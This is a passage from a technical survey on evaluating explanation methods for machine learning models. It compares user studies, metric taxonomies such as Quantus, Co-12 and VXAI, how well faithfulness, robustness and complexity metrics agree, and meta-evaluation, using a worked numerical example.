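But the participants' ranking probably reflects how easily people recognise a face from a few pixels. Guided backpropagation tends to highlight edges, and a sketch of the eyes and mouth is enough to recognise a smile, whatever features the classifier uses. So the experiment may favour the same dependence on edges that made this explainer fail the randomisation test of Adebayo and colleagues. The automatic score is also problematic because the masked faces are unlike the classifier's training data. Ten original faces, five for each emotion, are too few to separate three explainers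 well using a single classifier's answers.

*Explainability in Focus*, by Stumpf, Teso and Daly, reports that a 2025 research seminar recommended checking an explanation's technical validity before testing it on users. The seminar classed fidelity as an objective property, independent of human interpretation, which is close to Zhang and colleagues' definition. If Biessmann and Refiano had followed this order, they might have excluded guided backpropagation before showing participants any faces.

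### Learning to predict the model

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) reports a simulatability test with 1,150 people. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the model's prediction and an explanation, and then predicted the model's output for seven new images without explanations. Hiding the explanations during the test matters because an explanation could reveal the prediction. For example, an explainer that coloured the image red for one class and blue for the other would let everyone score perfectly without learning anything about the model.

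The score divides accuracy after training with explanations by accuracy after training without them:

utility = P(person predicts the model's output, with explanations) / P(the same, without explanations)

Colin and colleagues combine the results of the three sessions into one number. A value above 1 means the explanations helped. Different people took part in each condition, and a control group saw a map of visually conspicuous regions that did not depend on the model.

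They chose three tasks. In the first, a classifier distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, and participants had to discover this bias. In the second, the classifier sorted leaves into two plant families that laypeople cannot tell apart by shape. In the third, the classifier often confused kit foxes with red foxes.

| Explainer | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
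| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad helped significantly with the huskies, while the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients helped significantly with the leaves. None of the methods helped with the foxes. The best explainer depended on the task. Grad-CAM's heatmaps are probably detailed enough to show that a classifier uses snow, but too coarse to pick out the veins of a leaf.

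The husky task also shows that scoring explanations against human annotations can fail. An annotator would draw a box around the animal, but the explanations that helped people most had to direct their attention to the background. A pointing game using such boxes would have penalised explanations that exposed the bias.

Colin and colleagues compared utility with faithfulness, measured by the deletion metric, and found a weak, possibly negative relation. Some of the most faithful explainers by this measure were among the least useful. The evidence comes from six explainers and only two tasks in which explanations helped. Deletion also shares the baseline and out-of-distribution problems of all removal metrics. Still, the results show that a good deletion score does not guarantee utility.

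The study also tested complexity, measured by the size of the compressed heatmap. Simpler heatmaps were more useful for the huskies, but the results for the leaves were inconclusive. The best predictor of usefulness was how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked. When a heatmap marks the ears of both a kit fox and a red fox, it shows which region the classifier used but not which feature of the ears determined its decision, and a more faithful heatmap would not show this either.

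User studies of this kind are cheaper than commonly thought. Colin and colleagues put the cost of testing one explainer on one task at about $50. Their participants were laypeople, though, and experts such as doctors would cost far more and might benefit from different explanations.

### Ratings instead of performance

Researchers often ask people what they think of an explanation, which is easier than measuring what they can do with it. Schuff and colleagues collected such ratings for systems that answer questions from Wikipedia articles and list the sentences that support the answer. The public leaderboard for this task ranks systems by joint-F1, a score that combines how much the answer and the supporting sentences each overlap with human annotations. Seventy-five crowdworkers rated 10 real systems and 5 artificial ones, such as one that gave correct answers with random supporting sentences.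 Each person rated one system on 25 questions.

Most correlations between the automatic scores and the ratings were below 0.5. Schuff and colleagues then ran a factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden quantities that could account for the correlations among many scores. It found four:

- The first combined the automatic scores for the answer with people's ratings of whether the answer was correct.
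- The second contained the overlap scores for the supporting sentences, together with joint-F1, and no human ratings at all.
- The third contained people's ratings of how useful, consistent and usable the explanations were, along with three automatic scores, including joint precision and joint recall.
- The fourth contained the length of the explanation.

The automatic scores for answers therefore measured roughly what people meant by a correct answer. The score that ranked the systems did not group with any rating of the explanations. But the analysis covered 20 scores and only 15 systems, so including a few different systems could have changed the groups. Also, the explanations were supporting sentences, not attributions, though researchers use the same kind of overlap score for both.

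The relation between joint-F1 and the ratings also weakened over time. The correlations were moderate and positive among earlier systems, but lower and sometimes negative among later ones. Schuff and colleagues see this as a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure loses its value once people optimize for it. With only ten real systems spread over several years, the trend could also be due to chance.

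Ratings are also an imperfect measure of benefit. Schuff and colleagues cite a study by Buçinca and colleagues (2020) in which people preferred one of two decision aids and rated it as more helpful, but performed significantly better with the other. The seminar that Stumpf and colleagues describe therefore recommends measuring both how well people believe they understand a system and how well they perform.

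Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Cannot Explain*, tried to predict human ratings of explanations using automatic scores. They collected five ratings for each of 1,050 explanations of a model that estimates the chance of a football shot becoming a goal. The participants, who knew football, saw the players' positions and each feature's Shapley-based contribution, and rated how far they agreed with the explanation. The researchers then trained a classifier on some of the ratings to recognise explanations that people would reject, using the attributions and their faithfulness and stability scores as inputs.

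The classifier ranked an explanation that people accepted above one they rejected 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Methods based on the model's confidence (46%) or on how unusual the explanation was (49%) did worse. So even with human ratings to learn from, the automatic scores and attributions together predicted people's agreement only modestly. The study did not measure whether the explanations helped anyone judge a shot.

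Stradiotti and colleagues propose withholding the explanation and the prediction when the classifier predicts a rejection, and leaving the decision to a person. This would work well for the horse pictures. People would disagree with a heatmap of the source tag, and the system would stop relying on a classifier that had learned the wrong thing. If an unfaithful explainer had highlighted the horse instead, people would have agreed with it, and only the faithfulness score could have prevented the system from showing the prediction.

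## How authors group the metrics and where the groups overlap

Authors often disagree about what a given metric measures. In the five-axis division, replacing a network's weights with random numbers tests generalization. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* treats it as a test of faithfulness, and Subhash and colleagues class it as a test of robustness. Quantus, a software library of metrics, has a separate group for such tests. Two papers that report "robustness" may therefore have measured different things.

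### Six schemes side by side

*Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning*, by Yang and colleagues (2019), reviews about 40 sources under three headings: generalizability, fidelity and persuasibility. Persuasibility concerns how people understand and respond to an explanation. None of the headings is about robustness or complexity.

Zhang and colleagues started from faults in existing metrics, such as the need to build a special dataset, rather than from a survey of the field. They designed one metric for each of four criteria: objectiveness, completeness, robustness and commonness (agreement between explainers). They think explainers usually trade objectiveness against completeness, because an explainer can either give accurate values for the most salient regions or try to cover the difficult regions too. Their scheme has no criterion for complexity.

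Quantus, published in 2023, implements 27 metrics. *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) lists its six groups as faithfulness, robustness, localisation, randomisation, complexity and axiomatic metrics (tests of formal properties). Quantus covers only attributions, not explanations in the form of rules or examples.

Nauta and colleagues (2023) surveyed about 300 papers from seven years and named twelve properties, called Co-12. Six concern the content of an explanation: correctness, completeness, consistency, continuity, contrastivity and covariate complexity (how complicated the features in the explanation are). Compactness, composition and confidence concern its presentation, while context, coherence and controllability concern the user. This is the broadest of the six schemes, but measuring some of its properties, such as how far a user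 can interact with the explanation, requires experiments with people. Subhash and colleagues object that it leaves out fairness, safety and privacy.

Subhash and colleagues went through five years of papers from two leading machine learning conferences, followed the citations and searched for the terms they found. They kept only properties with a mathematical formula. By comparing formulas instead of names, they reduced the twelve Co-12 properties to robustness, faithfulness and complexity, plus homogeneity, which means that explanations are equally good for different inputs or groups of people. They have no group for agreement with human expectations.

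VXAI, Dembinsky and colleagues' scheme, comes from the largest search. They reviewed 1,459 papers, read 866 in full and kept 362 that proposed a metric or a variant of one. Only six of the 362 came directly from databases, and 317 came from reference lists. Authors usually introduce a metric in a paper about a new explainer and give it their own name, so keyword searches miss it. Dembinsky and colleagues followed references only backwards, from each paper to the ones it cited, so they may have missed recent metrics that nobody had yet cited. They merged more than 400 metrics into 41 groups and assigned these to seven properties. They left out user studies and did not test how the metrics behave in practice.

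The table roughly matches the six schemes to the five axes. Most entries in the objectiveness row measure plausibility, which is the opposite end of that axis.

| Axis | Yang and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Quantus | Co-12 | Subhash and colleagues | Dembinsky and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | fidelity | objectiveness, completeness | faithfulness, some axiomatic metrics | correctness, completeness | faithfulness | fidelity |
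| Robustness | none | robustness | robustness | continuity | robustness | continuity, consistency |
| Complexity | none | none | complexity | compactness, covariate complexity | complexity | parsimony |
| Generalization | generalizability, in another sense | none | randomisation | part of consistency | part of robustness | none |
| Objectiveness | persuasibility | objectiveness | localisation | coherence | none | plausibility |
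| No matching axis | none | commonness | other axiomatic metrics | contrastivity, composition, confidence, context, controllability | homogeneity | coverage, efficiency |

All six schemes include some form of faithfulness, and five include robustness. The schemes differ most in the generalization row. Yang and colleagues use "generalization" mainly to mean predictive accuracy, which Dembinsky and colleagues exclude from their scheme.

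### Properties and procedures

Dembinsky and colleagues point out that Quantus uses two kinds of label for its groups of metrics. Faithfulness, robustness and complexity are properties by which a user might judge an explanation. The other three groups collect tests that work in similar ways, such as by randomising the model.

Grouping by procedure can put together tests that rank the same explanations in opposite orders. In the running example, raising x1 from 1 to 1.1 raises the output by 0.3. A robustness test measures how much the explanation changes. The first entry of A changes by 0.3 and B does not change, so B scores better. A faithfulness test compares the change in output with the change the attribution predicts, which is 0.3 for A and 0.5 for B, so A scores better. Both tests alter the input in the same way, but averaging their scores would be meaningless.

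Grouping metrics by property can hide differences in what they evaluate. Comprehensiveness and remove-and-retrain (ROAR) both count as tests of faithfulness, but comprehensiveness scores one explanation of the model in use, while ROAR scores an explainer by training new models. A bank that wants to check one applicant's explanation can use comprehensiveness but not ROAR.

Dembinsky and colleagues therefore give each metric group two separate labels, one for the property and one for the procedure. They call the second label "contextuality" and divide it into five levels:

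| What the tester does | Metric groups |
|---|---|
| Examines the explanation and the input, without the model | 13 |
| Observes the model's outputs or internal activations | 13 |
| Alters the input | 7 |
| Alters or retrains the model | 6 |
| Uses specially built data or models | 2 |

Metrics at the first three levels can judge an individual explanation in use, while those at the last two judge an explainer more generally. A metric's level and the property it tests are related but not interchangeable. Every continuity test alters the input or the model, but fidelity tests occur at all five levels.

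The five axes also group some metrics by the property they measure and others by the procedure they use. Generalization, for example, covers both retraining and randomisation because both change the network, although a good explanation should stay similar after retraining and change after randomisation.

Dembinsky and colleagues also allow a metric to serve more than one property. Of the 41 groups, 32 serve one property, four serve two equally, and five serve one property and contribute partly to a second. If these assignments are right, most disputes about placement are about which single property a metric measures.

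### Randomisation tests and the meaning of "sensitivity"

Subhash and colleagues place randomisation tests under robustness because they use the same formula as tests of small input changes, the distance between two explanations. They want this distance to be small when the input changes slightly and large when the weights are randomised. When x1 rises to 1.1, A changes by 0.3, and when the model changes from f = 3x1 + 2x2 + x3·x4 to g = x1 + 2x2 + 3x3·x4, A changes by 2.45. Both results are good for A. B scores 0 on both tests, which is the best possible result on the first and the worst on the second.

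Placing the randomisation test under faithfulness suits its purpose better, because an explanation that ignores the weights cannot describe what the network learned. Dembinsky and colleagues have no randomisation group and appear to count these tests towards fidelity. But passing is weak evidence of faithfulness, since reversed Shapley values also pass. Putting the tests in a separate group, as Quantus does, at least prevents a pass from raising an average faithfulness score.

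A paper that reports "high sensitivity" should therefore state what the tester changed. The table lists the main cases that Subhash and colleagues describe.

| What changes | Desired change in the explanation |
|---|---|
| The input, slightly, while the output stays the same | small |
| The explainer's settings, such as the number of samples | small |
| The learned weights, replaced by random ones | large |
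| The training labels, shuffled before training | large |
| A protected attribute, such as gender | in line with the change in output |
| The weights, altered by an attacker who keeps the predictions the same | small |

The last case is debatable because the altered network may reach the same predictions for different reasons, and a faithful explanation would then have to change.

For protected attributes, Subhash and colleagues cite Dai and colleagues (2021), who require the change in the explanation to match the change in the model's output. Suppose the protected attribute x2 changes from 1 to 0. The output and A's entry for x2 both fall by 2. B still assigns 1 to x2, so it fails this test even though it is perfectly stable.

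"Sensitivity" is also the name of an axiom from Sundararajan and colleagues, which requires that a feature get a non-zero attribution if it is the only difference between the input and the baseline and the two produce different outputs. An explainer can therefore satisfy "sensitivity" in one paper and be criticised for "sensitivity" in another without contradiction.

### Localisation

Quantus treats localisation as a separate group, while Dembinsky and colleagues place it under plausibility because it measures whether an explanation matches what people expect. The right placement depends on where the marked region comes from. Suppose a heatmap of the classifier that recognised horses by a source tag puts 80% of its attribution on the tag and 10% on the horse. The score is the share of attribution inside the marked region. If a person outlined the horse, the heatmap scores 0.1 for plausibility.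 If the region is the tag, and edits to the picture have shown that the classifier relies on it, the same formula gives 0.8, which is evidence of faithfulness.

The largest metric group in VXAI, with 119 sources, covers comparisons with both human-annotated datasets and synthetic datasets that have a planted answer. Comparing explanations with marked data is therefore popular, but the size of the group doesn't indicate how much of that work tests faithfulness. Even a planted answer may not match what a network learned. Hedström and colleagues hold that a true ground-truth explanation requires perfect knowledge of the model.

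### Completeness

"Completeness" has at least three meanings. Sundararajan and colleagues use it for the axiom that attributions add up to the change in output from the baseline. In Co-12, it means the explanation covers all of the model's reasoning. Zhang and colleagues call an explanation complete if the features it treats as unimportant are in fact unimportant.

The axiom and the Co-12 property are independent of each other. The running example shows this if one counts an explanation as covering the model's reasoning when it assigns a non-zero value to every feature the model uses:

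| Attribution | Adds up to 6 | Covers every feature the model uses |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 2, 0.5, 0.5) | yes | yes |
| (5, 1, 0, 0) | yes | no |
| (3, 2, 1, 1) | no | yes |
| (3, 2, 0, 0) | no | no |

The last attribution fails both tests but has a lower infidelity than B = (5, 1, 0, 0). Tests of the axiom fit in the axiomatic group of Quantus, but passing them gives little information about whether an attribution is faithful.

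Dembinsky and colleagues dissolve the axiomatic group and assign each of its metrics to the property it tests. They also merge correctness with completeness, as Co-12 defines it, and call the combined property fidelity. They argue that incomplete explanations and partly incorrect ones both misrepresent the model and are very hard to test for separately. They accept that an explanation can be correct but incomplete, such as a heatmap that marks only one of several relevant features, or complete but partly incorrect, such as one that adds irrelevant features.

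This is too strong for users who care more about one kind of error than the other, such as the loan applicant and the scientist. Subhash and colleagues separate metrics that check for false positives from those that check for false negatives. An incomplete list also isn't necessarily misleading if it shows how much it leaves out.

### Consistency between models

Dembinsky and colleagues trace "consistency" back to Andrews and colleagues (1995), who wanted an explainer to give equivalent results on repeated runs. Later schemes, including Co-12, also expect different models trained on the same data to have similar explanations. Dembinsky and colleagues keep the first requirement but reject the second, because two models can make the same predictions for different reasons.

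Their argument is sound if the aim is to judge the explainer, since a faithful one must give different attributions for f and g. The comparison can still show whether a reason survives retraining, but only after a faithfulness test. Dembinsky and colleagues include only properties of the explanation itself, so their scheme has nothing that matches the generalization axis.

Contrastivity, the requirement that different cases get different explanations, is also hard to classify. Dembinsky and colleagues count it as plausibility because people expect explanations of different inputs to differ. Schuster and Boge treat it as part of robustness.

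### Equal quality for different groups of people

An average score can hide that an explainer works worse for some people than for others. Suppose a dataset contains 80 men and 20 women, and the explanations have a mean infidelity of 0.1 for the men and 0.5 for the women. The overall mean is 0.18, much closer to the men's score. On any of the five axes, the tester would see the difference only by calculating scores for men and women separately.

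*Gender Bias in Explainability* (Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues, 2025) gives a medical example in which a system misdiagnoses a man and a woman with identical symptoms. The explanation of the woman's diagnosis reveals the error to the doctor, but the explanation of the man's highlights symptoms that look relevant, so the doctor trusts the wrong diagnosis. The model treats both patients equally, but only the woman benefits from the explanation.

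To look for such differences, they tested six explainers, including LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients, on five language models. Two tasks used 1,610 pairs of sentences that differ only in gendered words, such as "she" and "he". The model had to name the gender of the whole sentence in one task and of its subject in the other. A third task used 1,675 pairs to test whether a model could recognise stereotypes. In the last task, the model had to predict from descriptions of 4,997 male and 1,175 female defendants whether they would reoffend. They used seven metrics to measure the faithfulness, complexity and robustness of the explanations.

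The scores for men and women differed significantly in 72.4% of 5,040 combinations of dataset, model, explainer, metric and training run. Chance alone would produce about 5%. Even a very small difference can be significant when there are many sentences, but in 54.8% of the combinations the difference was also at least a fifth of a standard deviation. The results for the defendants are harder to interpret because the men and women also differed in other ways, such as their criminal records.

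Dhaini and colleagues then trained two models from scratch on the paired sentences, which are perfectly balanced by gender. More than 80% of the runs still showed a significant difference. They conclude that the explainers contribute to the disparity and that biased training data cannot be the only cause.

Even with balanced data, a model can treat the genders differently. A classifier could learn to answer "female" if it finds a feminine word and "male" otherwise. It would always be right, but removing "she" would change its answer, while removing "he" would not. Comprehensiveness would then differ between the genders even for a perfect explainer. Dhaini and colleagues report that, for a given model, explainers often favoured the same gender on the faithfulness metrics. They take this as a sign that the direction of the difference depends more on the model than on the explainer.

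There is better evidence that the choice of explainer matters too. On both tasks about naming gender, the Gini index for RoBERTa, the largest model, differed by gender in all five runs with LIME and SHAP, but in none with plain gradients or integrated gradients. This does not show which explainers are wrong. The model may really use fewer words to recognise one gender, in which case LIME and SHAP could be correct and the gradient methods could be missing the difference.

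Dembinsky and colleagues exclude fairness from VXAI because it concerns the model's behaviour. That reason does not apply to homogeneity, which concerns the quality of the explanations. But homogeneity does not need its own axis, because one can compare groups on any existing axis by reporting its scores separately for each group.

### Computing cost and coverage

VXAI includes efficiency, which covers the time an explainer takes, the range of models it can handle and whether it needs access to their internals. Dembinsky and colleagues found only one group of efficiency metrics, execution time, and no formula for the range of models. They regard efficiency as a bonus to consider after fidelity, stability and ease of understanding.

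How much computation an explainer uses affects its scores on the other metrics. Exact Shapley values for the running example require the model's output for all 16 sets of features, while B's explainer never runs the model. For larger models, explainers such as LIME and KernelSHAP give noisy results with too few samples. A comparison that allows each explainer one minute may therefore produce a different ranking from one that lets each run until its results stabilize.

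Coverage is the share of cases for which an explainer returns an explanation. Most attribution methods return numbers for any input, so their coverage is complete. Coverage matters for rule sets that apply only to some inputs, and for systems that withhold doubtful explanations, as Stradiotti and colleagues propose. Suppose an explainer has a faithfulness correlation of 0.9 on 80 inputs and 0.2 on the other 20, for a mean of 0.76. Withholding the 20 poor explanations raises the mean to 0.9 without improving any explanation. This may be right for users, but a comparison with an explainer that covers all 100 inputs is fair only if the tester also reports coverage.

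## Whether the metrics agree and what combining them does

If the metrics on an axis measure the same property, they should rank explainers in much the same order. Shanklin and colleagues proved that faithfulness metrics can reverse one another's rankings, but they used a model built for the purpose. Experiments on trained networks show that disagreement is common in practice. In these experiments, some metrics also agree almost perfectly but may still be wrong.

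### Reliability tests from psychology

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) checks whether metrics for heatmaps give consistent results, as psychologists do with tests for traits they cannot observe directly, such as anxiety. A metric is reliable if its results are consistent, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Reliability alone does not establish validity, because a metric can consistently measure the wrong thing.

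They explained 10,000 CIFAR-10 images with the plain gradient, gradient × input, DeepSHAP and deep Taylor decomposition (a relative of layer-wise relevance propagation), and added an edge detector as a control. The first metric was the usual AOPC, which removes the highest-ranked pixels first. The second was the AOPC that removes the lowest-ranked pixels first, where a small value is good. The third was the correlation between each pixel's attribution and the drop in output when that pixel alone is removed. They filled removed pixels with either the dataset mean or random colours.

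When the highest-ranked pixels were replaced first, gradient × input did best with the dataset mean as the filling, and DeepSHAP did best with random colours. When the lowest-ranked pixels were replaced first, the best two methods with either filling were deep Taylor decomposition and the edge detector, which beat two real explainers although it isn't one itself. Gradient × input came last.

Tomsett and colleagues found two likely reasons. First, an edge detector gives low scores to evenly coloured areas such as sky, and replacing part of the sky with another plain colour removes little information. Second, DeepSHAP and gradient × input produce negative attributions, so removing the lowest-ranked pixels first removes evidence against the class. This should raise the output, but the network was already over 99% confident on 59% of the images, where the output could hardly rise. On the 1,600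 images where the network's confidence was at most 80%, both explainers did better than a random order.

To measure consistency across images, they treated each image as a judge that ranks the explainers by their scores, and computed Krippendorff's α:

α = 1 − observed disagreement between judges / disagreement expected by chance

The agreement score is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for random ones, and researchers often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value was 0.48, for removing the 100 highest-ranked pixels first and replacing them with the dataset mean. Without the edge detector it was 0.37. The single-pixel correlation never exceeded 0.18.

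That threshold is strict. With two explainers and many images, α equals (2p − 1)², where p is the share of images on which the better explainer wins. A p of 80% gives an α of only 0.36, and an α of 0.65 requires a p of about 90%. A low α doesn't prove that the metric is at fault, because one explainer may describe the network better on some images and the other on the rest. In either case, a developer can't count on the explainer with the best average being the best for the next image.

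They also compared the metrics with one another, image by image, for each explainer. The single-pixel correlation was only weakly correlated with the highest-first AOPC (0.00 to 0.34). Its average score was close to zero for every explainer, probably because changing one pixel out of 1,024 rarely affects the output enough to measure. The two versions of AOPC were positively correlated (0.11 to 0.77). Since a high value is good for one and bad for the other, an explainer tended to do well on one test for the same images on which it did badly on the other. This may be because some images lose their label easily whichever pixels are changed first. Pictures of frogs, for instance, scored better than other classes on the highest-first test and worse on the other.

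All this comes from one network, and Tomsett and colleagues claim only that such metrics can be unreliable, not that they always are.

### Agreement within an axis

In *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods*, Stassin, Englebert and colleagues (2023) compared 14 metrics on nine explainers for convolutional networks, using 2,000 images each from ImageNet and CIFAR-10. They added three controls that ignore the network: a random heatmap, an edge detector and a fixed bright spot in the center. For each pair of metrics, they computed Kendall's τ. Ties aside, this is the share of explainer pairs both metrics put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 0.9 means the two metrics put 95% of the pairs in the same order.

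| Pair of metrics | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, VGG-16 | CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini index and entropy | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Max- and average sensitivity | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Weight randomisation and random logit | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| Faithfulness correlation and single-pixel correlation | 0.82 | 0.73 | not significant |

The Gini index and entropy gave nearly the same ranking, so computing both added little. The same was true of the two sensitivity metrics. Even when τ is high, though, two methods can swap places in a way that matters to a developer, as SmoothGrad and VarGrad did in the results of Decker and colleagues.

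The faithfulness metrics agreed least, and no pair of them correlated significantly in all three settings. Even pixel flipping and a version that removes patches instead of pixels correlated significantly only on CIFAR-10 (0.79). The random heatmap ranked well under both on ResNet-50, perhaps because scattered holes damage an image so much. No faithfulness metric ranked all three controls badly in every setting, although the controls contain no information about the network.

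Metrics from different groups did not correlate significantly with each other. This is consistent with the groups measuring different properties, but a test on only a dozen explainers could easily miss a moderate correlation.

*DocXEval* found more agreement between metrics. It scored 13 explainers with 17 metrics on four models that read documents such as forms and receipts, across eight datasets. AOPC, faithfulness correlation, sufficiency and two related metrics correlated strongly with one another. This may partly be because removing whole words or image patches changes the output more than removing single pixels does. These metrics also used the same feature groups and baselines, so their agreement doesn't show that the ranking of explainers would stay the same with another baseline.

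Infidelity and monotonicity had no correlation with any other faithfulness metric in that study. Monotonicity checks whether the output moves steadily in one direction as the tester adds or removes features in order of importance. Explainers almost always failed this check, because any reversal, however small, counts as a failure. Stassin and colleagues had already run into this problem and replaced the pass-or-fail result with a percentage. Infidelity, in a version that adds noise to the inputs, gave nearly the same score to every explainer except the two based on attention weights. Because a score that hardly varies cannot correlate with anything, these results show that these versions of the metrics could not tell the explainers apart, not that either metric measures a separate property.

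Three of the complexity metrics, the Gini index, entropy and the count of features above a threshold, correlated with one another at about 0.54 to 0.66. The Gini index and entropy correlated much more strongly on photographs. Because *DocXEval* scores groups of features, the explainers no longer differ in whether their heatmaps are fine or coarse, and the metrics may correlate less on the differences that remain. Effective complexity had almost no correlation with the other three, which is unsurprising because it is the only one of the four that runs the model.

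### Agreement that may be mistaken

LATEC is a larger benchmark that also covers 3D scans and point clouds (objects stored as sets of points in space). Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) used it in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* to score 17 explainers with 20 metrics of faithfulness, robustness and complexity. For each explainer, they tested whether metrics of the same property gave it more similar ranks than chance would.

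On images, the metrics usually agreed about KernelSHAP, DeepSHAP and expected gradients, a relative of integrated gradients that averages over many baselines. They agreed in only about 27% of cases for occlusion, gradient × input, Score-CAM and DeepLIFT. KernelSHAP ranked near the bottom on most metrics, and metrics agree more easily on a very poor explainer than on the order of those in the middle.

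The robustness metrics seem to measure at least two different things. Integrated gradients ranked first of 17 on both the local Lipschitz estimate and max-sensitivity, but 11th or 12th on the three relative stability measures of Agarwal and colleagues. Its ranks across all six robustness metrics had a standard deviation of 5.2, compared with about 4.9 for ranks drawn at random. Gradient × input and DeepLIFT show the same split. All three explainers multiply by the input or its difference from a baseline, which leaves many attributions close to zero. These near-zero values probably dominate their relative stability scores.

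The complexity metrics agreed almost perfectly, but Klein and colleagues trust them least. All three gave high complexity scores to the heatmaps of Grad-CAM and similar explainers, although these usually show one compact blob that is easy to take in. The formulas treat each pixel separately, so they score a few scattered dots as simpler than a connected region, and their high agreement shows only that they share this flaw.

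The best overall explainer also differed between studies. Expected gradients was consistently among the best for faithfulness and robustness in LATEC. *DocXEval* included it under the name GradientSHAP, but the four best explainers for faithfulness there were occlusion, raw attention, feature ablation and integrated gradients. In LATEC, rankings mostly carried over between datasets and networks for the same type of data, but not between photographs, scans and point clouds. Doing well on photographs is therefore not a good reason to choose an explainer for text.

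### Testing the metrics themselves

Meta-evaluation means evaluating the metrics instead of the explainers. In MetaQuantus, a meta-evaluation framework by Hedström and colleagues, a metric's scores should barely change under a minor disturbance, which leaves the predicted class unchanged. They should change clearly under a disruptive one, which changes the class. One test adds noise to the input, for example up to 0.001 in either direction for a minor disturbance and up to 1 for a disruptive one. The other multiplies the network's weights by random numbers around 1, with a standard deviation of, for example, 0.001 for a minor disturbance and 2 for a disruptive one.

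The combined score is the average of four numbers between 0 and 1:

- After a minor disturbance, the average p-value of a statistical test comparing the scores before and after. A high p-value means there is no sign that they changed.
- After a disruptive disturbance, one minus that p-value.
- After a minor disturbance, the share of cases in which an explainer keeps its rank.
- After a disruptive disturbance, the share of cases in which the score gets worse.

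The table gives the results for ImageNet, averaged over the two tests.

| Group | Metric | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Pixel flipping | 0.70 |
| Faithfulness | Faithfulness correlation | 0.48 |
| Robustness | Local Lipschitz estimate | 0.62 |
| Robustness | Max-sensitivity | 0.61 |
| Complexity | Gini index | 0.64 |
| Complexity | Entropy | 0.56 |
| Randomisation | Weight randomisation | 0.70 |
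| Randomisation | Random logit | 0.60 |
| Localisation | Relevance mass accuracy | 0.58 |
| Localisation | Pointing game | 0.54 |

As a baseline, a metric that returned random numbers would score about 0.5 on three of the four parts. On the fourth, it would keep an explainer's rank a third of the time, because the ImageNet test used three explainers. Its combined score would be about 0.46. Faithfulness correlation did no better than random numbers in this test. It scored 0.48 ± 0.08, and explainers kept their rank in 34% of cases after small changes to the input and 33% after small changes to the weights. It estimates a correlation from a random sample of pixel groups, so a larger sample might have helped.

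Other low scores reflect how MetaQuantus works more than how good the metric is. With entropy, no explainer changed rank after a minor disturbance, which is a perfect result, but the p-values were low (0.17 and 0.22) because the statistical test detects even a tiny shift if most images shift in the same direction. The pointing game returns only a hit or a miss, so a hit both before and after a disruptive disturbance is a tie, which MetaQuantus counts as a failure. Another reason for the pointing game's low score, according to Hedström and colleagues, is that a marked region may be so large that almost any heatmap hits it.

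The requirement that a metric react to disruption is also doubtful for faithfulness, because MetaQuantus recomputes the explanation after disturbing the network. For example, the model 3x1 + 2x2 has Shapley values (3, 2), which have an infidelity of zero. If the disturbed model is x1 + 2x2, its Shapley values (1, 2) also have an infidelity of zero. Both scores are correct because both explanations are exact, but MetaQuantus requires the score to get worse. Similarly, when Fel and colleagues damaged real networks, the faithfulness of the explanations hardly changed.

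Hedström and colleagues warn that a reliable metric need not be valid. A high combined score can justify dropping the less stable of two metrics that measure the same thing, but it can't show that either measures faithfulness.

Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, build reliability checks into the design of new metrics. They arrange four photographs in a square, two of the class being explained (the targets) and two of other classes, and assume that the evidence for a class lies mainly in the photographs of that class. Positive attribution on the targets counts as true positive and negative attribution as false negative. On the other photographs, positive attribution counts as false positive and negative attribution as true negative. All the usual classifier scores can be calculated from these four quantities. Suppose the targets receive 6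 units of positive attribution and 1 of negative, and the other photographs receive 2 of positive and 3 of negative. The precision is 6/(6 + 2) = 0.75, the sensitivity is 6/(6 + 1) = 0.86 and the specificity is 3/(3 + 2) = 0.60.

To check such a metric, they compute Krippendorff's α across images, as Tomsett's team did. If α is high, the explainer that has scored best so far will probably score best on new images. A second check is whether the same images score low with every explainer. If they do, the metric can help find images or classes that are hard for the network. Both uses depend on the assumption about where the evidence lies. A network that recognises huskies by snow will also find evidence in a snowy photograph of another class, so a correct heatmap would have lower precision.

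### Combining scores into one

Developers choosing one explainer often want a single number. The table lists the scores for the two explanations in the running example, A = (3, 2, 0.5, 0.5) and B = (5, 1, 0, 0). MeGe and the weight randomisation test again compare the models 3x1 + 2x2 + x3·x4 and x1 + 2x2 + 3x3·x4.

| Axis | Metric | A | B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | Deletion area (low is good) | 1.75 | 1.75 | tie |
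| Trustworthiness | Faithfulness correlation (high is good) | 0.995 | 0.951 | A |
| Trustworthiness | Infidelity (low is good) | 0.125 | 1.75 | A |
| Robustness | Max-sensitivity (low is good) | 0.3 | 0 | B |
| Complexity | Gini index (high is good) | 0.375 | 0.667 | B |
| Complexity | Entropy (low is good) | 1.13 | 0.45 | B |
| Generalization | MeGe (high is good) | 0.60 | 1 | B |
| Generalization | Weight randomisation, correlation (low is good) | −0.33 | 1 | A |
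| Objectiveness | Pixel bias (low is good) | 0 | 0.16 | A |
| Objectiveness | Relevance mass accuracy (high is good) | 0.50 | 0.83 | B |

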